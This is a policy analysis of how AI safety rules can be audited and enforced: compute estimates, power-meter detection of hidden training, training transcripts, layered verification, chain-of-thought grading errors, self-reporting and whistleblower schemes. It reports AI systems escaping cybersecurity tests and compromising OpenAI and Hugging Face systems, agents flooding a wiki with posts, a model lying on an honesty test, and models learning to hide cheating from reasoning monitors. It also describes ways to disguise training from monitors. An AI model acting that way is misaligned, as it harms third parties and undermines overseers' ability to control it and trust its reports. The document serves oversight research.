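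In its framework, OpenAI names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Forlini reports that, after adopting the framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law each time, with possible penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

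OpenAI says it complies. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI says the framework remains the basis of its approach and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

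OpenAI writes that it reviews the risk tiers for each category before accepting a risk, which supports the allegation. But it also says it estimates risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it promises to publish "details" of its assessments without saying that these will include the tiers. The allegation is weakest for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI lists no tiers for that category.

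The allegation is strongest for loss of control, for which the framework describes three tiers. OpenAI calls most of them "exploratory" but says it currently estimates this risk. It published some relevant results for Astra, including that it was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls, but that comparison does not place either model in a tier. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results, so OpenAI may have had to publish more than its own framework promised.

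Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. An auditor could find out by asking for the dated records of the three decisions. The records would not settle whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers, because that depends on what the rule requires. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty in court, so the Midas Project cannot force an answer.

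### Why self-written rules are easy to deny

A company that writes its own rules can leave itself discretion and later claim to know best what the words meant. OpenAI had used this defence before. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cyberattack rating. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not do this, but Gallagher notes that the company had also acknowledged having no robust way to measure this ability.

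In another case Gallagher describes, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project has also accused the company, now called SpaceXAI, of possibly breaking California's law by failing to publish transparency documents.

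A company with two overlapping documents has even more room to argue that it followed the rules. OpenAI can point to its Preparedness Framework when critics cite its newer framework. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 is much thinner than its voluntary policy and sets risk tiers without binding safeguards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the SB 53 framework, because it requires so little.

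A regulator could answer questions about unclear rules in advance and share the answers, as Formula One does. It could also interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But either measure might encourage developers to promise less. To prevent that, someone other than the developers would have to set minimum standards. Gallagher points to US accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and the SEC oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has defended the law's open wording, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best rules.

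### What has been carried out and what is only promised

Ziosi concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers. OpenAI promises to assess its framework itself at least once every 12 months, but says only that it "may" consult outside experts. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois measure, SB 315, also deals with independent audits. An audit requirement will add little if developers can choose a lenient auditor.

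Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct by auditors. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. But if developers can choose between certifiers, the certifiers may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat apparently did.

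The industry's own commitments are not legally binding. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch tests as they happen, making it harder for a developer to run ten tests and log only five, but they would still depend on the company for access. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

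*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's work, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times).

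The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

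These requests produce only the developers' own accounts, but written answers make later denials harder. A false or misleading answer can bring its own fine, much as a missing message can in finance. A developer that has told the AI Office it tested the final version can no longer say it thought testing a near-final one was enough. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, but it would still need the logs to find out whether the developer followed its own testing procedure.

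## Checking whether training runs followed the rules

Even complete test logs contain little information about how a developer trained its model. Inspectors need other evidence to enforce a rule on training runs, and how much of it exists depends on what the rule restricts.

Computation takes chips, electricity and time, so a developer that exceeds a limit on training compute leaves traces outside its own files, for example in a data centre's power use. A required step, such as a safety test halfway through a run, should produce a dated record and a saved checkpoint, and inspectors can check whether either is missing or backdated. A banned method may leave no such trace, because one changed line of code can alter what a model learns without using more chips or electricity. Inspectors can find such a change only by reading the code and data, running them again or talking to staff.

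### Counting the computation

Inspectors can estimate a run's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the length of the run, and the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' capacity that goes into training. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, ran for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, which comes to about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

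The number of chips and the length of the run are fairly easy to check. Utilisation is harder, because it depends on the developer's software and on how long the chips spend waiting for data. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the true figure is 42, they miss 5 per cent of the computation, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under some proposed rules, an error of that size could hide a whole model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans at every mental task until it is safe to do so. It would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above about 10^22.

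People could keep using existing models, so a data centre with 10,000 chips could lawfully spend a month answering customers' questions. But if inspectors knew its computation only to within 5 per cent, they could not rule out a secret training run half the maximum size the ban allows, or about 50 smaller runs that each needed approval.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and lists MIRI's as having a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The table shows how quickly a developer could reach each threshold at 40 per cent utilisation.

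| Threshold in MIRI's proposal | FLOP | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 7 hours | 6 months |
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 3 days | 5 years |

The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group of that size would take years to reach the banned amount, but it could pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks with no inspector watching.

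Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans that start at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A hidden run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be 0.05 per cent of the higher limit, so inspectors could ignore it.

Measurement error also makes it harder to catch a developer that goes slightly over a limit. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and inspectors' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. To accuse no more than 1 per cent of the developers that train exactly up to the limit, the enforcement body must disregard any reading less than 11.6 per cent above the limit. A developer that exceeds the limit by 3 per cent then has only about a 4 per cent chance of being caught. Because a developer exactly at the limit already has a 1 per cent chance of being penalised, the penalty must be more than 31 times the gain to deter the breach. If the standard deviation were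 1 per cent, the chance of detection would rise to about 75 per cent, and a penalty of 1.4 times the gain would be enough.

Measuring for longer reduces errors that vary at random from month to month, because they partly cancel out. A 5 per cent monthly error, for example, shrinks to about 1.4 per cent of the total for a year. The error from a wrong assumption about utilisation does not shrink, because inspectors repeat the assumption every month. Inspectors could avoid estimating utilisation by counting all the capacity a developer occupies, as Formula One does with its teams, but they would still not know what the chips were doing.

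### Using a power meter

A power meter could show whether a data centre that claims only to serve customers is also training models. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically calculate at the same time, exchange their results and start again, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. In tests on simulated data where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

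They also simulated eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked, and it hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to get an equally good model while using the disguise, which would cancel out much of the gain from a small breach.

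If inspectors ran the day-long check every day at that false-alarm rate, an honest data centre would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Real data centres may also be harder to read than simulated ones. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone trained a model, not which model or how.

### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors need a developer's records to check what it trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that developers keep a "training transcript" containing the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved along the way.

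Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only selected segments. They would load a saved checkpoint on a computer they trust, train it on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript. The two may differ slightly because computers round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. If the difference is larger than rounding can explain, something in that part of the transcript is wrong.

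*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a procedure for proving which data a developer used to train a model. The developer has to fix the order of the data in advance and store the seeds, the numbers that determine the run's random choices, but can otherwise train as usual. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the original run's computation.

For the run of 10,000 chips, 1.3 per cent is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 1,000 chips roughly four days. Inspectors would therefore need a sizeable data centre of their own, or one that both sides trust. Checking a small developer's small run would take much less computation.

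Shavit also warned that a developer might be able to construct a false transcript that ends in exactly the same model as the real one, so inspectors can't rely on matching the final model alone. The developer should file hashes of its checkpoints and data during the run, before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose to check.

Dated checkpoints also help enforce required steps. Suppose a rule requires a safety test once a run has used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer must file a hash of the checkpoint that day. If the developer trains for another week before running the test, the dates show the delay. Inspectors can also run the test on the stored checkpoint to learn what the developer would have found had it tested on time. If the rule instead required the test halfway through the run, the developer could claim that it had planned a longer run and was not yet halfway.

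Inspectors cannot tell from a transcript whether the developer also did work that the transcript omits, however carefully they check it. To find out, they have to add up the computation in all the transcripts and compare the total with what the chips could have done. If that comparison has a 5 per cent error, a secret run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP may go unnoticed.

### Six layers of verification

Because each method misses something, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several together. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer's declared work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody was using a hidden data centre. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could confirm all three if fully developed.

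| Layer | What it observes | What it still needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own logs of their work | Secure designs that leading chipmakers adopt | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable taps, and software to compare the data with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
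| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of computation, compared with re-run segments | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better estimates of utilisation | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Little new technology | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff | Little new technology | Some people lie well |
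| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Agencies willing to do the work | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Some layers cover gaps in others. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips that lack secure logs. None of this equipment helps at a data centre that inspectors have not found, but an intelligence agency might find or an employee might reveal the site. Interviews could begin years before secure chips are available.

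The layers together are less likely to expose a breach if they fail at the same time. If each of the six has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a breach and all are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 74 per cent. If the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the other three, the chance is only 36 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but taps and sensors both rely on trusted computers to analyse the data, and a small, loyal group of employees could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

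The layers would also miss many smaller breaches, because Baker and colleagues designed them for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Two thousand chips running for two months at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

Most of the equipment does not exist yet or has had little testing. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not been peer reviewed, found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they expect determined states to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

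A state or developer might refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of a breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

### Putting inspectors inside the company

Until the technology is ready, people may have to do more of the checking. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that wider access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technical tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this idea furthest by proposing Whole-Lab Inspection.

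Under this proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and examine equipment. Most of these records already exist, because companies log their experiments and often record employees' screens. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the logs for possible breaches.

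With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules on how developers train models as well as on how much computation they use. They could limit how long AI systems may do research without supervision, or measure how much a model's capabilities improve during post-training. They could also check whether the training data covers only permitted subjects, such as medicine.

The proposal does not specify the smallest run that inspectors could detect. According to the proposal, inspectors would make unapproved training as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air traffic control. In principle, inspectors with every log could find a run of any size at a site they can enter, but they could not examine every job. Suppose a company starts 5,000 jobs a day and a search program flags 1 per cent of them. If each flagged job takes an hour to examine, this task alone requires six or seven inspectors,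 and they would still miss any unapproved run that the program fails to flag.

AI Frontiers suggests looking first at the jobs that use the most computation. This is a sensible way to find a large secret run, but a banned method can appear in a small job or in one part of an approved run. Inspectors would also need to examine some small jobs at random.

The most obvious objection is that inspectors would learn a rival's trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets are already easy to steal, because employees change jobs and computer systems are vulnerable. This only partly answers the objection, because a spy may get some of the secrets, late and at some risk, while an inspector could read nearly all of them as part of the job. The problem would be smaller for a domestic regulator, whose inspectors would not work for a foreign rival. But they could still take what they learned to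 a competitor, as a PCAOB official did when he moved to KPMG.

A government might also keep inspectors out of a classified site. AI Frontiers suggests that the other side could respond by restricting exports or sabotaging the work. Those threats might deter a large secret project, but few governments would carry them out because another had exceeded a limit by 3 per cent.

### Finding hidden data centres

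Inspectors can enter only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten say that enforcing a computation limit involves three tasks, which are controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the third task to fail first as limits become stricter. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Chips hidden before an agreement began are harder to find.

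Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable if they have at least about 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips, which use about 10 megawatts of power. A data centre of this size usually has large cooling equipment that stands out on a fairly small building. Smaller ones use cooling equipment like that of hospitals and hotels. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

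If the owner does try to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected. Sales records provide another check. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only 1 per cent of those chips.

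*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a paper, concludes that a pause in AI development seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 chips. But that figure measures the size of a site, and a smaller site can do the same computation by running for longer, so it works as a limit on training runs only if developers cannot take the extra time. With 1,000 chips, a developer could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days and reach 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

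A commenter on the summary points out that letting companies run existing models makes monitoring harder, because heavy computer use is no longer suspicious. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues propose could help at known sites, but not at hidden ones.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 after three years, which is less than the 5 per cent error in measuring today's run. Regulators would then have to lower the limit and search for much smaller sites. MIRI's proposal therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could enforce this restriction partly through interviews, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

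The estimate of 10,000 chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also leave out legal obstacles and what should happen after someone finds a breach.

### Graders that saw a model's reasoning

Developers have already broken one of their own rules on training methods, apparently by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The rule is that developers must not give the grader access to the chain of thought.

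Rules against grading a model's reasoning are meant to keep that reasoning useful for catching misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read another's reasoning on programming tasks. This could reveal cheating far better than watching only the second model's actions and outputs. But if the grader lowers the score whenever a model writes that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

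In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that an error in training a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

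Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier breaches of this kind by Anthropic. An error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. METR helped clear up the confusion.

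Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, praised OpenAI in the same article for seemingly avoiding the problem. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect such errors. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had used an affected grader in 1.5 per cent of attempts. Redwood had based its praise partly on how openly OpenAI's models described their intentions, so even specialists could not reliably tell from outside whether a developer had followed the rule.

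Someone with access to the training records could have found the larger errors with little effort. Redwood suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have exposed the 8 per cent error. The chance of including at least one affected sample is more than 99.9 per cent (1 − 0.92^100). That chance falls to about 78 per cent for an error that affects 1.5 per cent of attempts, and to 1 per cent for one that affects 0.01 per cent. An auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including an attempt affected by the smallest error.

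These figures assume that the sample covers every type of task and that the auditor knows what to look for. An auditor who checked only programming tasks could have missed Anthropic's 8 per cent error, however many samples they took. Redwood proposes another test, in which a computer changes only the written reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the score changes. The computer can repeat this many times. Redwood estimates that one person would need a couple of weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for catching these errors before training.

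There is no sign that either company broke the rule on purpose. To rule out intent, an inspector would have to find out who changed the code, when, and whether anyone had noticed. A company that repeats the mistake after discovering it has a weaker excuse, since it knew it needed better checks. Redwood guesses that many of Anthropic's teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

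It is also hard to tell whether the breaches did harm. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing everything down, but does not know. It says none of the errors it found while developing the model poses a significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

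OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how well people could monitor the models. Redwood was mostly reassured, but pointed out that these tests could miss a rare effect. If a model had occasionally written about a dangerous goal and the grader had marked it down only then, the model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal without changing in any other way. Redwood put the chance of harmful suppression of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent. To judge this better, outsiders would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which is commercially sensitive.

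A regulator adopting the rule would have to define it carefully. Anthropic discloses that it also used tools that could read the reasoning to filter some training examples from earlier models. A ban on showing reasoning to graders during reinforcement learning would permit this, but a ban on any training that takes the reasoning into account would not. Redwood adds that rewarding a model only for its final answers can also change how it reasons, so a developer could follow either version of the rule and still produce a model whose reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour.

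## Self-reporting and whistleblowers

OpenAI found its grading error by searching its own records, after outside specialists had missed it. When a breach leaves no trace outside a company, the easiest way to learn of it is from the company or one of its employees.

Suppose 10 per cent of releases involve a breach, and each inspection costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a breach if there is one. An enforcement body then needs 50 inspections to prove one breach, at a cost of $50 million. If it instead checks insiders' reports at $100,000 each, and one report in ten leads to proof, each proven breach costs $1 million. Insiders would matter much less if an inspection cost $10,000 and never missed a breach, because proving a breach through inspections alone would then cost only $100,000.

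### Why an offender might report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic model of deterrence. An offender that stays silent expects to lose pF, as in Becker's condition. It will therefore report its own breach if the penalty for doing so, r, is no higher:

r ≤ pF

If the body sets r equal to pF, an offender pays the same on average whether or not it reports a breach, so the offer does not make breaches more attractive. A lower r would bring in reports more reliably but would also make breaches cheaper.

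Suppose an offender that doesn't report itself has a 5 per cent chance (p) of being caught, and the penalty (F) is $44 million, so it expects to lose $2.2 million. Out of 100 developers, 20 would gain $3 million from a breach and commit one, while the other 80 would gain less than $2.2 million and comply. The body inspects 25 releases and catches one offender on average.

Now the body offers a penalty just under $2.2 million to any developer that reports a breach before an inspection begins. All 20 offenders report. Each still gains about $800,000 from its breach, as it did on average before, and the other 80 developers still comply. The body has to inspect only a quarter of the 80 releases with no reported breach, so it carries out 20 inspections instead of 25. It also learns of 20 breaches instead of one, and can order the missing tests.

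Another advantage, according to Kaplow and Shavell, is that offenders who report face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. A company that dislikes risk would rather pay $2.2 million than take a one-in-20 chance of losing $44 million.

The body must still keep inspecting the silent developers, because if p falls to zero, nobody has a reason to report.

### When companies stay silent

Self-reporting can only preserve deterrence that already exists. If p were 0.1 per cent, a developer that stayed silent would expect to lose only $44,000, so it would not report a breach if it then had to pay a penalty higher than that. Legal fees alone might exceed that amount, and the developer would then stay silent even if the body waived the penalty.

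A report may also lead inspectors to look at other files. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they then prove other breaches, which would cost the developer $20 million. This adds $2 million to the expected cost of reporting, so r can be no more than $200,000. The body could promise not to look further, but a developer could then report a small breach to protect a larger one. Formula One's accepted breach agreements guard against this by requiring the team to confirm that it has disclosed everything.

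A developer cannot report a breach it does not know about, and it may prefer not to look. Suppose a search of past training runs costs $300,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a breach. If the developer does not search, it expects to lose $220,000 (10 per cent of $2.2 million), so even a complete amnesty would save it less than the search costs. A regulator could solve this by requiring the search, since an inspector can easily prove that a developer never ran one.

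### Evidence from US environmental rules

The EPA has rewarded self-reporting since 1995. Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that under its Audit Policy, the agency cuts or waives civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The EPA can still take back what the company gained by breaking the rule.

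A company that breaks a rule on purpose does so because its gain, g, exceeds the expected penalty, pF. If it has to hand over all of g when it reports, it does better by staying silent. The policy should therefore attract reports mainly from companies that broke a rule by accident or gained little from it.

The evidence broadly fits this prediction. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared self-reported violations with those the EPA detected itself, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor. They questioned the EPA's claim that the policy was a success, and raised the possibility that companies disclose trivial violations to distract regulators or discourage inspections. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but were caught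 breaking environmental law. Companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, than to disclose more serious breaches of emission limits or permits.

Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage self-reporting. Jodi Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that companies were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument predicts. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no such effect. But its comparison group consisted of companies that regulators had caught, usually by inspecting them. That group may therefore have faced unusually many inspections, which could hide an effect.

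Self-reporting may also help predict a company's later conduct. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among those with a history of problems. A new AI regulator would have few past records, and so little basis for reducing scrutiny when a developer reports itself.

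### Minor violations in college sport

US college sport relies heavily on self-reports. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) regulates how universities recruit athletes and what they may give them, and it requires universities to report their own violations. The least serious violations, called Level III, are isolated or limited and bring no more than a minimal advantage. Universities report thousands of these each year. The usual penalties are small, such as barring a coach from contacting a recruit for a few weeks.

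Some reports are trivial. The University of Oklahoma once reported that three athletes had eaten too much pasta at a graduation banquet, and had each of them donate $3.83 to charity. The NCAA later said this had not been a violation.

A university has good reason to report such minor violations, because the NCAA counts an established history of reporting them in its favour if it later faces a serious case. A long list of reports shows that the compliance office is looking for problems. But a university that hides payments to its star players can report excess pasta as easily as an honest one, so the list is weak evidence about whether it is hiding anything serious.

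An enforcement body can test for this by comparing self-reports with the results of random inspections, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico compared them with the EPA's own cases. Suppose random inspections show that 30 per cent of breaches are serious, but a developer reports ten breaches, none of them serious. If its breaches were typical and it reported them all, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7^10). The developer might be better than most at preventing serious breaches, so the result would justify an inspection but not a penalty.

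The NCAA can also treat several Level III violations together as a more serious Level II case. This stops a university from breaking the same small rule repeatedly and receiving only a trivial penalty each time, but it gives the university a reason to stop reporting before its violations add up to a Level II case.

### Paying whistleblowers

An employee may report a breach even if the company prefers to stay silent. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes that reward companies for reporting often also protect the employees involved, but schemes for employees to report their own misconduct are rare. Most whistleblower schemes are aimed at people who know about a breach, whether or not they took part.

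The SEC runs the best-known whistleblower scheme. If a person voluntarily provides original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

Suppose an engineer thinks reporting a swapped checkpoint has a 50 per cent chance of costing her $1.5 million in future earnings, an expected loss of $750,000. If her report has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a $44 million penalty, an award of 10 per cent is worth $880,000 on average, so she gains by reporting. If the penalty were $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, even a 30 per cent award would be worth only $60,000 on average. Rewards tied to penalties therefore work badly for minor breaches unless the penalties are large.

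There is some evidence that money encourages employees to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but the industry may differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

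Critics worry that rewards encourage false reports. The SEC pays nothing for a tip that doesn't lead to a successful case, and lying to it is a crime, but its staff still have to sort through the tips. In the year to September 2024 it received almost 25,000, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits in health care.

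Rewards can also encourage delay. If a repeated breach raises the eventual penalty from $4 million to $20 million over two years, a 10 per cent award grows from $400,000 to $2 million. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long, and someone who waits may lose the award to a colleague who reports first. Rewards may also lead employees to bypass the compliance office and go straight to the regulator. To discourage this, the SEC treats employees who report internally first as having reported to it on the same date, provided they report to the SEC within 120 days.

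### Protecting staff at AI companies

Laws that protect AI company staff mostly ban retaliation and offer no reward. SB 53 has protected some employees in California since January 2026. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It went to committee and has not become law.

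| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
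| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities; breaches of federal law; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test the final version of a model, but tests an earlier one. A safety tester in California could report this under SB 53, because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks. An engineer who trained the model and noticed the swap might fall outside SB 53's protection, although California's general employment law protects people who report illegal conduct. The proposed federal law would cover the engineer, but she might have to show that the swap created a substantial danger, because breaking a company's own framework does not violate federal law.

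SB 53 requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Anonymity offers limited protection when only four people knew about a test. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox revealed them.

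### OpenAI's incident disclosures

Self-reporting depends on what a company knows and what it thinks it has to report, as OpenAI's recent disclosures show. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how experimental models escaped from the company's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A lower penalty for self-reporting could not have brought an earlier report, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to report.

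CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials did know about another episode and chose not to disclose it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's AI agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Without an agreed definition of a reportable incident, that explanation was hard to refute.

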